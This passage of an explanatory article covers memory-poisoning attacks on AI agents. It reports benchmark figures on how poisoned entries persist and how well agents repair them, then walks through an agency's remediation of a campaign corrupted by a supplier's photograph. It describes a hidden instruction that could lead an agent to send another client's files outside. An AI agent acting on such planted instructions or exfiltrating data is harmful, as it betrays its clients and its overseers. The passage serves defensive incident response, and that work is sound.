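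Across all combinations, the malicious content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it later caused the harm the attacker intended. The researchers then gave each poisoned agent a neutral repair request that didn't identify the bad entry. The agents removed or neutralised the entry in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they did so while keeping all the harmless memories they were supposed to keep in only 56.1%. An agency that checks only whether the false battery life is gone might not notice that the Writer has also lost the client's banned words.

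Results varied widely between combinations. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory software, repair succeeded in 93.3% of poisoned cases when the agent ran in OpenClaw, but only 24.0% when it ran in Hermes, another agent program. The researchers ran each case once per combination, and a language model judged most outcomes, agreeing with human annotators about 91% of the time. Those limits are very unlikely to explain a gap of 69 percentage points, so a studio should test repair on its own system before an incident.

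The agency has an advantage over the agents in the benchmark if its log links each note to its sources. A program can then quarantine only the notes that came from the supplier's photograph. If the links are missing, the agency can restore a copy of the memory from before the photograph arrived, then add back later notes after a person has checked them. The benchmark didn't test either method.

### Repairing the camera campaign

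When the customer complains, cuts 1 and 2 are online and cut 3 is due to go out that evening. The agency cancels the upload, disables Intake's key and quarantines the photograph with its 28 derived assets. It also quarantines the script and shot list, because the Writer had read the product sheet, and the camera-bag advertisement, because the false figure had reached it through the Writer's notes. Until someone rules out a hijacking, the agency holds everything else Intake has written since it opened the photograph, including work for other clients.

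Quarantining all 28 assets doesn't mean remaking them. The amount of work depends on what was wrong with the supplier's material.

| Fault | What to remake | What can leave quarantine after a check |
|---|---|---|
| False battery life in the caption | Product sheet, and any script or cut that mentions the figure | 12 keyframes and 12 clips |
| Last year's lens in the picture | Product sheet, keyframes and clips that show the lens, and cuts that use them | Keyframes and clips that don't show it |
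| Hidden instruction | The photograph and anything a hijacked agent altered | Assets that match the real camera and contain no readable trace of the instruction |

To fix the false battery life, the agency corrects the product sheet from the manufacturer's record, and a person compares the keyframes and clips with the real camera. If they match, 24 of the 28 assets can return to use without another call to an image or video model. The Editor then changes the captions and re-exports the affected cuts.

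The wrong lens takes much more work to fix. The agency has to rebuild the product sheet, then the keyframes, clips and cuts, because each is derived from the one before. Image models often produce a different picture from the same prompt, so a new keyframe may not match the shots around it. The Reviewer has to check the neighbouring clips too, and a person has to accept each rebuilt cut.

A hidden instruction may leave all 28 assets looking correct, so the most important evidence is then the log of tool calls, which can show whether Intake sent another client's files to an outside address. If it did, replacing the photograph won't recover the files. The agency has to tell the other client what left the library and when, and change any passwords the files contained.

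The Publisher's record lists where cuts 1 and 2 went, so the agency can replace them there and ask partners to do the same. Reposted copies may remain online, and the watermark can help find some of them. Replacing the video doesn't inform customers who bought the camera because of the 20-hour claim, so the client may need to publish a correction. A news organisation would also have to publish a correction if a false reference had reached a broadcast report. The agency should keep the original cuts in quarantine, since the client or a regulator may later ask what the public saw.
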